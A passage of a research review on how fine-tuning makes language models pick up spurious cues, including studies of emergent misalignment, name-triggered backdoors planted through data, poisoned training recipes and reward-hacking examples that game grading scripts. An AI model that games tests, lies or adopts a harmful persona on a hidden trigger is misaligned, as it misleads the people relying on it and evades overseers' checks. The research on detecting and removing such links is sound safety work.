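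Cleaning the training texts by having language models paraphrase them removed some kinds of cue better than others. HTML tags and stray punctuation usually disappeared, but dates and country names often survived because they could be read as part of the meaning. In one comparison, paraphrasing reduced the share of predictions that a planted cue could control from 50.1% to 18.8%.

### Why a higher rank can help or hurt

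To study the effect of rank, the researchers put the cue in half of one class's training examples. The cue was either faint (one inserted item) or heavy (items amounting to 10% of the text's length). They then compared accuracy on test data with the same pattern of cues and on test data with no cues. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, for a 335-million-parameter model on film reviews.

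| Cue | Amount | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country names | One | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| HTML tags | One | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Dates | One | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Country names | 10% | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags | 10% | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Dates | 10% | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

With a faint cue, the gap grew with rank for country names and HTML tags. With a heavy cue, it shrank.

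Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, suggests a reason. Adding the cue to any text shifts the model's representation of the text in nearly the same direction:

φ(text with cue) = φ(text) + αψ

Here φ is the representation, ψ is the direction of the shift and α is its strength. A single detector can pick up ψ, but judging a review requires several detectors, so a heavy cue can dominate a rank-1 update. A higher rank lets the model also learn about the reviews.

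For a faint cue, Mateos Salles argues that the shortcut alone is enough to fit the training data, so the model uses the extra rank to sharpen it. This is less convincing because the cue appears in half of one class's examples in both experiments, so it leaves the same reviews unexplained in each. The 2025 paper gives a simpler explanation, that a low rank limits what the model can memorise, including a faint cue. This fits the gaps of less than a point for country names and HTML tags at rank 1. Dates may be an exception because the model reads a date such as 2014-09-25 as several tokens, so even one date is a fairly strong cue. Mateos Salles does not present the theory as a formal proof.

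A smaller gap also does not show that a model has stopped relying on the cue. Suppose a model always follows the cue when it is present, and without it recognises a share p of the reviews in the marked class. The cue appears in half of that class, and the class counts for half of the accuracy score, so

gap = (1 − p) / 4

If p rises from 54% to 84%, the gap falls from 11.5 points to 4, even though the model still follows every cue. The shrinking gaps are therefore good evidence that a higher rank helped the model learn the task, but not that it would resist a misleading date. Nor is the gap of 0.95 points for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, at rank 1 with a heavy cue, good evidence of resistance, because a model that followed every date would have about the same gap if it recognised 96% of the unmarked reviews.

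By the same reasoning, the gap can be at most about 10 points when there are five possible answers. Several of the smaller models reached this limit on the common-sense questions, so they almost never chose the marked answer unless the cue was present.

Much of the effect of rank also came from short training. For the smallest model with a heavy cue, the gap at rank 1 fell from 20.1 points after 500 training steps to 5.3 after 30,000, while the gap at rank 64 fell from 7.0 to 4.3. Full fine-tuning on film reviews also produced gaps of 1.5 to 14.8 points, so the problem is not specific to LoRA.

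### From a word to a whole concept

In some of these experiments, the researchers drew dates at random from a wide range of years, and the models learnt to respond to dates in general. Natural data can also link a label to a broad category. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of training reviews in which burgers and salsa appear with praise. A model may then label a complaint about a "Thai steak" positive, although those words never appeared in training, because it has linked the label with food.

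They used ChatGPT to mark which reviews mentioned concepts such as food, service or music. Its labels for "service" matched human labels 90.4% of the time. They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the original reviews and on a filtered set. For most concepts, the filtered set kept reviews that mentioned the concept only if they were positive.

Their measure of bias compares a concept's effect on positive and negative reviews:

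Δ(label) = accuracy on reviews with that label that mention the concept − accuracy on those that do not

bias = Δ(positive) − Δ(negative)

Suppose mentioning food raises accuracy on positive reviews from 90% to 95% and lowers it on negative reviews from 90% to 80%. The bias is then 5 − (−10) = 15 points. For datasets with five ratings, the bias is the average difference over every pair of ratings. The table shows some of the results.

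| Reviews | Concept | Bias, original data | Bias, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants (CEBaB) | Food | −0.71 | 14.94 |
| Restaurants (CEBaB) | Ambiance | −0.90 | 7.02 |
| Shoes (Amazon) | Colour | 1.38 | 14.99 |
| Businesses (Yelp) | Food | 3.42 | 3.93 |
| Businesses (Yelp) | Service | 2.44 | −3.85 |
| Films (IMDB) | Music | 12.07 | 8.25 |

The bias for service on Yelp became negative because the filtered set kept only the negative reviews that mentioned service. The changes in scores are better evidence than the individual scores, because reviews that mention a concept may be easier or harder to classify. That could explain part of music's score of 12.07 before any filtering.

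The same filtering affected the link with food very differently in CEBaB and Yelp. Dataset size may matter, since CEBaB has 7,350 training reviews and Yelp has 34,184. But CEBaB also has five possible ratings while Yelp has two, and DistilBERT was already over 93% accurate on Yelp, so the cue may have added less to what the model could predict from the rest of the text. Filtering also shrinks the training set, which may be one reason accuracy fell by 8 points on CEBaB reviews that did not mention food.

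To test whether a few words caused the bias, Zhou and colleagues masked the ten words most closely associated with each concept. Across eight concepts, the average size of the bias fell only from 4.90 to 4.41 points. They conclude that the models had learnt more than a link with particular words. But the test is not very strong, because their method tends to pick unusual words. For colour, it masked "taupe" and "champagne" but not "black".

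Adding counterexamples worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT insert a mention of the concept into reviews with the less common label, such as a sentence about limited food options in a complaint about a zoo. This lowered the average bias to 2.74 points, and accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept rose by about a point. They report similar patterns for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned with LoRA.

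### Does training for consistency entrench the link?

Once a model has learnt to link a word to a label, further training on its own answers might strengthen the link. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested this with restaurant reviews filtered so that a mention of ambiance perfectly predicts the label.

The researchers used LoRA at rank 32 to fine-tune models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on half of these reviews (2,019). Each model then labelled other reviews, and the researchers fine-tuned it again on those labels. Five methods encouraged consistency. One kept whichever of three answers the model was most confident in, and another kept an answer only if the model repeated it in a different format.

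This second round of training had no systematic effect on the link. On the counterexamples, reliance on ambiance fell in half of 173 runs, and the average change for each method was less than 4 percentage points. By contrast, the same methods usually made models more likely to agree with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

This may be because a model that already applies the ambiance rule will label new reviews by the same rule, so training on its labels teaches it little. Consistency training also did not reliably remove a link that was already strong, so the result is no reason to worry less about such links.

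Two other methods directly trained the models to respond the same way to a prompt with and without a misleading cue. Matching the models' answers reduced reliance on ambiance by an average of 13.2 points, while matching their internal activity increased it by 9.5. With only 20 runs per method, neither was significantly more likely to reduce reliance than to increase it.

### Three ways of fine-tuning on answers

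A language model that writes answers can also learn a cue that appears in the answers themselves. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three fine-tuning methods on such data:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce good answers
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one
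- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which uses individual answers marked as good or bad.

Three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, were trained on data with patterns planted in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The table shows average accuracy on ordinary test questions, in per cent, first with patterns in 10% of the training examples and then in 90%.

| Task | Pattern in the correct training answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
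|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Always between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Maths | Contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Questions about a passage | Contain a certain word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions about a passage | Contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a passage | Never come from its opening part | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
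| Questions about a passage | Always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Following instructions | Use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that more spurious examples often make models worse. In the table, accuracy fell in 12 of the 21 comparisons and rose in nine, and many of the changes were under one percentage point. Accuracy on two further instruction tasks was mostly close to zero, so we can learn little from them.

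The largest drops in accuracy came from training data that taught the model to give no answer or to ignore part of the passage. Planting a word or a date had little effect on accuracy, but the models may still have learned those cues. The study measured whether answers were correct, not how often they contained the cue, and an answer with an unnecessary date can still be correct.

SFT suffered most when the correct training answers were "no answer", but the method may not be the cause. The SFT models made three passes over the data while the others made one, and their learning rate was at least four times as high. Shuieh and colleagues do not report the size of their training sets, so their results cannot show whether small datasets are more vulnerable.

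### Removing part of what fine-tuning changed

If fine-tuning stores a cue separately from the rest of the task, it may be possible to remove the cue afterwards. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, tried this on three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using full fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference into simpler parts with a method called singular value decomposition:

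ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part works like a rank-1 LoRA update. It measures how far the input points in the direction v, then adds a multiple of u to the output. The number σ sets the part's strength, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. Sun and Troitskii discarded the weaker parts (the "tail") and added the rest back to the original weights, without any retraining.

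They tested this on CivilComments, MNLI, QQP and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a claim that shares many words with the evidence is usually true. In each, they measured the difference in accuracy between examples that fit the cue and those that do not. Keeping between 5% and 20% of the parts reduced this gap in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 23% to 68%, and overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. (The abstract mentions a reduction of "up to 5×", but a 68% reduction is only about threefold.)

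On CivilComments, keeping the weakest parts of the update instead of the strongest caused accuracy to collapse before the gap had shrunk much. Keeping a random selection gave results in between. Sun and Troitskii suggest that patterns useful for most examples produce the strongest parts, while less consistent patterns, including many spurious correlations, produce the weakest.

However, the "tail" makes up most of the update. About three quarters of the parts are needed to account for 90% of the update's total strength (the sum of the squared σ values), so keeping 5% to 20% of them moves the model much of the way back to its original weights. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from undoing fine-tuning. Comparing their method with shrinking the whole update by a constant factor would help to separate this effect from that of removing the tail specifically.

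A developer also needs to know how much to cut. The method itself requires no labels for the cue, but measuring the gap requires them. Sun and Troitskii measured it at several settings and reported the best reductions they found.

LoRA did not produce the same benefit. On CivilComments, models fine-tuned with ranks from 16 to 256 had a smaller gap only when they were also less accurate. Sun and Troitskii think that a fixed rank forces the task and the cue into the same few directions, whereas full fine-tuning can spread them out.

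They also tested a planted cue, similar to the dates in film reviews, by adding a marker to every negative training review and to no positive ones. On test reviews where the marker was equally common in both classes, accuracy fell from about 88% before fine-tuning to 51% after it. Keeping just 5% of the update's parts raised accuracy to 87%, but only by returning the model almost to its original behaviour. The model had learnt mostly to rely on the marker, so the update had no useful part to keep.

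## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour on unrelated topics

The cues described in the earlier sections affect a model's answer only when they appear in the input. Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's answers to questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

### Archaic bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on requests to name a bird species. Each answer was one of 208 outdated names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model then began to answer general questions as if it were living in the 19th century, including questions about how nations should manage immigration and which inventions would most change everyday life over the next twenty years.

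The effect depended heavily on the model. It was much weaker in an open-weight model, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), which later reused the data, found no significant effect in Qwen3-8B.

For comparison, Betley and colleagues also compiled lists of modern bird names and of Audubon's names that are still in use. The second list is the closer control because its names share a book and a subject with the outdated ones and differ only in still being used. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the smaller Gemma-3-4b on names still in use, an average of at most 4.9% of the models' answers seemed to come from the 19th century. But these models also changed little when trained on the archaic names alone, so this result provides little evidence about GPT-4.1.

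In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless answers about personal tastes and history that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as one that gave Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the dataset also included 3,000 ordinary examples without it. The fine-tuned model normally still identified itself as ChatGPT, but it often took on Hitler's identity when asked to use the unusual format. When the researchers trained on the 90 examples alone, the persona also appeared without the format.

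### Insecure code and its controls

The insecure-code result comes from an earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Its dataset has 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and gets an answer containing a security flaw that they did not ask for and are not told about. Models fine-tuned on it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

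Two control datasets did not produce broad misalignment. One paired the original requests with secure code. In the other, the educational control, users asked for the insecure code for a purpose such as teaching a class on security, so learning to write insecure code does not by itself cause the effect.

Later tests make the educational control look weaker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same educational data and again found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the questions included added text about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the added text. In GPT-4o, the rate after educational training was only 0.3%.

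The measured size of the effect also depends on which answers researchers count. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the insecure code, a judge rated 59.1% of its answers to general questions as misaligned. With incoherent answers removed, the figure was 4.0%.

### A trait that every example shares

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trace the insecure-code result to how the dataset was made. GPT-4o wrote the code under instructions to hide the flaws as a malicious programmer would, so the malicious persona accompanied the task in every example.

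They describe a model's answer y to a prompt x as a mixture over the personas p that the model could adopt:

P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) × P(p | x)

Suppose the malicious persona gives a harmful answer to a certain question 40% of the time and the other personas never do. If the model adopts the malicious persona with probability 0.1%, the rate of harmful answers is 0.04%. If fine-tuning raises that probability to 10%, the rate rises to 4% without the model having to learn anything new about the question's topic.

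The equation holds for any model because it only splits a probability into parts. The empirical claim is that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset makes the shared persona more likely for every prompt, including those on other topics.

Other studies support the idea that the original model already represents such personas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity that made a model give more misaligned answers when researchers strengthened it. The pre-training documents that activated it most strongly quoted morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single pattern caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and the same technique brought misaligned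 models almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and found many stories about villains and domination. These experiments show that the patterns can cause the behaviour, but the search is weaker evidence about where the patterns came from, because a document can activate a pattern without having helped to create it.

The original model also seems to influence which questions are affected. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

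But the shared persona does not become equally likely for all prompts. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the prompt included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned. This is consistent with the equation, since P(p | x) depends on the prompt, but the account still needs a reason why the persona spreads widely in some experiments and stays near the training context in others.

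Misbehaviour learned in fine-tuning may spread more widely when the training context resembles the model's usual way of responding. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models trained to misbehave under a prompt that assigned them a character, such as a competitor. First training the model to respond under that prompt as it would by default made the later misbehaviour spread more widely in all nine conditions. With the competitor prompt, for example, a score of how much reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) was confined to its training context fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

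The result with the educational prompt is harder to explain on this account. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the educational data teach the model a teacher persona, which is harmless on other topics. If so, a prompt about preparing a class should elicit that persona. With that prompt, however, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers, including the claim that women belong in the kitchen.

### Why the trait can dominate the update

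The account also predicts where fine-tuning stores the trait. Each training example contributes a gradient, the change in the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues split it into a part due to the trait and a part due to the task, and make three assumptions:

1. The trait's part points in the same direction for every example, and only its size varies.
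2. The task is complex, so its average part is spread over many directions. Insecure code, for instance, includes database attacks, memory errors and passwords written into the code.
3. The link between trait and task is surprising to the original model, so the trait's part is large. Safety training may add to the surprise by suppressing harmful personas.

For one weight matrix, the total change after N examples is then proportional to

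N × ᾱ × uvᵀ + N × μ + noise

where ᾱ is the average size of the trait's part, uvᵀ is its direction and μ is the average of the task's part. Suppose that ᾱ is 2 and that μ has a size of 1, spread evenly over 25 directions, so that each gets 0.2. After 1,000 examples, the trait's direction has accumulated 2,000 and each task direction 200. Differences between examples partly cancel, so if they also have a size of 1, they add up to only about √1,000, or 32. The trait is by far the strongest part of the update, although no label identifies it.

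Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the strongest part of the update found by singular value decomposition is close to the trait's direction. In two of their experiments, on medical advice and finance, that part accounted for 60% and 63% of the update's total strength. It was on average more than twice as strong as the next part, and the rest declined smoothly. These figures match the theory's prediction, but they alone do not establish that the strongest part is the trait rather than something else the examples share, such as their format.

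Sun and Troitskii found the opposite in classifiers, where spurious correlations seemed to lie in the weaker parts of the update. Differences in set-up could explain this. Sun and Troitskii used full fine-tuning on labelled data where only some examples contained the cue, and it sometimes pointed to the wrong label. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used LoRA on data where all or most examples shared the trait. The strongest part of the update may hold whatever is most consistent across the examples, which is the task in Sun and Troitskii's data and the trait in Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' data.

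### Fine-tuning without the shared direction

To remove the link, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tune the model twice, in a method they call GRASP:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. In each matrix that LoRA changed, find the strongest part of the update, given by the directions u and v.
3. Discard that update and fine-tune the original model again, removing from each gradient g its component along uvᵀ:

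g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

Here ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the gradient lies in that direction. The method doesn't change the original weights' component in that direction, so the model can still represent the trait. It only stops fine-tuning from making the model depend more on the trait.

They tested the method on the insecure code, on 7,049 conversations with subtly wrong medical advice, and on Reddit posts about personal finance. The Reddit dataset had 2,385 posts that GPT-4o had classified as right-leaning and 1,022 neutral ones. They then had the model fine-tuned on these posts continue text on topics such as healthcare, immigration and gun control, and scored each continuation 1 if it leaned right, 0 if it leaned left and 0.5 otherwise. The model fine-tuned on code had 32 billion parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each. A dash marks an unreported figure.

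| Training data | Measure | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers (%) | – | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Insecure code | Code with security flaws (%) | 39.9 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Medical advice | Misaligned answers (%) | – | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Medical advice | Fit with the training style (0 to 5) | – | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Finance posts | Average political score | 0.336 | 0.473 | 0.397 |
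| Finance posts | Financial content (0 to 5) | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The insecure-code result is the most convincing, because misalignment disappeared while the model continued to write insecure code. Removing the strongest part should have impaired that coding if the part had encoded the task. Another experiment used a direction found by comparing answers that a judge had labelled aligned or misaligned. Misalignment fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data but was back to 3.3% after two, apparently because the model learned to store the persona in another way.

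The medical result depends on a small number of answers. Each model gave 800, so the drop from 2.7% to 0.5% is a difference of fewer than 20.

The political experiment is closer to what might happen by accident, since people wrote the posts for their own purposes, although the researchers chose the skew. GRASP removed more than half of the drift to the right. The researchers also say it improved performance on the financial task, but the improvement is only over ordinary fine-tuning, which had made the model's financial answers much less substantial. Both fine-tuned models did worse on this task than the original. The researchers report no model trained on politically balanced posts, so some of the drift could come from training on Reddit posts in general.

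Common ways to restrain fine-tuning are less selective. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical advice or unsafe advice about extreme sports, then measured how often they gave unsafe advice on other topics. They fitted the line

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For a given pair of topics, roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes and families. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so unsafe advice spread less mainly when the model had also learnt less of it on the training topic. In Qwen2.5-14B, changing the rank of LoRA or the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) altered the slope β by at most 0.13.

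Restricting which layers could change had a larger effect. Between medical advice and home repairs, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. But the choice of layers hardly mattered when the trait was excessive flattery, which was about as common on new topics as on the training topic.

### Clean examples can strengthen a link

Clarke and colleagues show that adding ordinary examples to weaken an unwanted trait can strengthen it instead. They added the name "Michael" to requests for a bird species and gave archaic names as the answers. They then added requests from "James" or "Alice", answered with names from Audubon's book that are still in use.

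When trained on 600 archaic examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered 8.1% of Michael's general questions in a 19th-century manner. With 20,000 clean examples added, the figure was 71.9%, while it stayed low for James and Alice. Gemma-3-4b reached 77.3%. Longer training does not explain the rise, because the figure was only 7.7% when Gemma trained for just as long on a dataset of the same size with only 100 archaic examples.

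The true rates are probably lower, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that it had counted as 19th-century and found a consistent persona in only 55.5%. Many of the others contained scattered archaic phrases. These phrases also appeared only in answers to Michael, so the link with the name is real even though the persona is often incomplete.

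The link can also form when the training answers show no sign of the trait. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to respond only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no words, and the copy never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, it answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of the other users'. A copy of the same model can pick up the trait from subtle patterns in the numbers.

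A third experiment used harmful behaviour. The unwanted examples were answers that gamed a stated scoring rule, for instance by filling a definition with keywords. Each came with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers use this kind of instruction, called an inoculation prompt, so that the model associates the bad behaviour with the instruction and does not show it in ordinary use. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks, with a standard instruction to be helpful.

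Every training set had 970 examples. When all of them were unwanted, 6.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers to general questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only 194 were unwanted and the other 776 were clean, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the standard instruction. These figures come from the worst of five checkpoints in each run, which raises them slightly.

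The effect was stronger when the clean examples resembled the unwanted ones. Replacing the clean examples with general instructions reduced the rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with maths problems reduced it to 6.0%. In the bird experiment, the effect was strongest when the clean answers gave modern names for the same birds, and almost absent when the clean examples were general instructions.

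### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the unwanted examples, the task and the name always appear together, so either could account for the trait. Let b_task and b_name be the shares of the trait that the model attributes to each. With n_p unwanted examples and n_c clean ones, and leaving out random noise, training minimises

n_p(1 − b_task − b_name)² + q × n_c × b_task² + a × b_task² + c × b_name²

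The first term is the error on the unwanted examples, where the two shares should add up to 1. The second is the error on the clean examples, where the task appears without the trait. Here q measures how similar the clean task is, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The last two terms penalise changes to the original model. The name is a small part of the input, so the model needs a larger change in its weights to respond to it, and c is much larger than a. The solution is

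b_name = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

General questions from Michael contain the name but not the task, so only b_name affects the answers to them.

With the illustrative values from Clarke and colleagues, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 unwanted examples, the penalty is 50 for attributing the whole trait to the task and 1,500 for attributing it to the name. The model therefore attributes 96% to the task and 3% to the name, and Michael's general questions hardly bring out the trait. If there are also 100,000 clean examples of the same task, attributing the trait to the task causes an error on each of them, which raises the penalty to about 100,000. The name now has the lower penalty, and its share rises to 76%.

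| Unwanted examples | No clean examples | 1,000 clean | 10,000 clean | 100,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The number of unwanted examples limits how far clean ones can strengthen the link. In the German experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the model learnt nothing from 400 unwanted lists, but with 500 it began to answer Michael in German. If q is 0, clean examples have no effect, which matches the results with general instructions in the bird and German experiments.

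The regression fails in other cases. It predicts that the name's share stays near zero without clean examples, however many unwanted ones there are, but Gemma learnt to answer Michael in German from 50,000 unwanted lists alone. It also assumes that a trait attributed to the task will not appear in general conversation, but it did in the insecure-code experiments. When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice without any clean data, it became misaligned on general questions. Adding clean examples confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger but had little effect on its strength there.

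These clean examples, in which Alice makes a request and gets an ordinary answer, strengthen the link because the name now separates the two kinds of answer. Requests from Michael with ordinary answers would weaken it. If every review in a dataset were positive and mentioned Spielberg, a model could label them all correctly without using the name. Adding negative reviews of other directors' films would make the name useful.

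### Are these spurious correlations?

The link between "Michael" and the 19th century fits the definition of a spurious correlation well. The name is an input feature that predicts the kind of answer in the training data but has nothing to do with naming birds. The main difference from a word tied to a label is that the name triggers a general manner of answering, which extends to questions about money or forests.

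The original insecure-code dataset fits less well because it contains no such cue. Every example has the trait, so nothing in the input predicts when it will appear. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call the link between the task and the persona spurious because the two are roughly independent in the broad range of text used for pre-training and go together only in this dataset. This resembles the restaurant reviews in which every positive review mentions the ambiance, since the training data fit both a narrow rule and a broader one. But the two rules can give different answers for a restaurant review, such as one that praises the food without mentioning the ambiance. The narrow rule doesn't apply to a question about gender roles, which involves neither code nor security.

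It is also less clear that the model has made a mistake. Someone who uses obsolete bird names may well be writing in the 19th century, and a programmer who hides security flaws may well mean harm, whereas "Spielberg" does not make a review positive. The trait reasonably explains the training answers, and it is unwanted because the developer intended to change only one kind of answer. That intention is sometimes hard to state. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the task in the medical dataset is itself to give misaligned advice, so they could only ask whether the model confined such advice to medicine.

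Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless, so fish was a cue that perfectly predicted the poison. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the standard general questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, as were 4.3% when a user asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry. The model had linked fish with harmful answers in general. Testing it only on the standard questions would have revealed no problem, and new recipes alone would not have shown that the harmful behaviour extended to other topics.

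## How dataset size, model size and pre-training change the effect

The cases so far differ in task, cue, model and amount of data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one variable. A few studies have varied the amount of training data, the amount of pre-training or the model size while keeping the rest of the experiment much the same.

### Smaller datasets do not always amplify more

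Hall and colleagues found that amplification in image models did not grow steadily as the training set shrank, even though chance skews small samples more than large ones. They used CIFAR-100, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in 100 classes, and randomly labelled half of the classes positive and half negative. The cue was inversion, which makes an image look like a photographic negative. At one setting, they inverted 80% of the images in the negative classes and 20% of those in the positive classes, so 80% of the inverted images belonged to the negative classes.

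Hall and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on subsets containing 10% to 100% of the images. Networks with less data made more passes through it, so that all of them had the same number of updates. They then measured amplification in rates on new images, using Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure. Accuracy rose steadily with more data, but amplification was greatest at an intermediate size and fell when the training set was larger or very small.

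With plenty of data, a network can model the classes more accurately. Hall and colleagues suggest that with very little data, it overfits to accidents of the sample and fails to learn the planted link, so it can't amplify that link. They did not test this explanation separately.

Poor accuracy alone lowers measured amplification, so low amplification in the smallest datasets does not show that a model is reliable. In the example above, a network guessing at random would label 50% of the inverted images negative, 30 points below the true share, so it would count as weakening the link.

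So smaller datasets do not always cause more amplification. But Hall and colleagues kept the planted link equally strong at every dataset size and measured only that link, so their result does not cover the accidental links that small samples add. Their smallest training set also had 5,000 images, more than many fine-tuning datasets have, and their networks were not pre-trained.

Pre-trained language models can learn some cues from far fewer examples. RoBERTa seemed to learn the cues in COPA's answers from no more than 100 examples. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, rewrote inference pairs as fill-in-the-blank sentences. BERT favoured neither label before fine-tuning, but a few training examples were enough to bias it towards "entailment". Balancing the examples by word overlap partly prevented this bias.

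The HANS results from Utama and colleagues and from Tu and colleagues suggest that reliance on word overlap similarly rises and then falls as the dataset grows, but neither group measured amplification in terms of rates.

### How much pre-training a model needs to prefer the core feature

A pre-trained model may be able to detect a core feature and still not use it. To test these separately, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on sentences whose labels fit both a grammatical rule and a surface rule. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" (the grammatical rule) and contained the word "the" (the surface rule), while every negative sentence had neither, so a model could label every training example correctly by learning either rule.

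Warstadt and colleagues built 20 tasks by pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, such as sentence length and capitalisation. Each test sentence had one feature of the pair without the other. They scored each model from 1, if it always used the grammatical feature, to −1, if it always used the surface feature.

They pre-trained three versions of RoBERTa on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words. They also tested the public base version, which they estimate was pre-trained on about 30 billion words. To test how easily each model's preference would change, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule. The table shows roughly how many counterexamples each model needed before it favored the grammatical rule.

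| Words of pre-training text | Preference without counterexamples | Counterexamples needed per 10,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface rule | More than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Surface rule | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | Surface rule | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Mixed, often the grammatical rule | 10 or fewer |

Most of the models could learn each rule when it was the only one that fitted the data, but those pre-trained on less than 100 million words handled two grammatical features poorly. Models therefore learnt to detect most of the grammatical features long before they preferred to use them.

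The preference also depended on the cue. Models rarely relied on sentence length but readily relied on capitalisation. The base version of RoBERTa usually did not rely on the word "the", even when that word predicted the label perfectly.

This is compatible with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' argument that pre-training keeps its influence only where the training data do not vary. If "the" and the "-ing" form always occur together, the data do not vary in the direction that separates them, so pre-training can determine which one the model uses until counterexamples add that variation.

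Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for the smaller amounts of text, so the comparison does not separate the effect of pre-training from that of model size. The sentences also came from templates, and recognising a verb form is much simpler than judging whether one sentence implies another, so the numbers of counterexamples may not carry over to real tasks.

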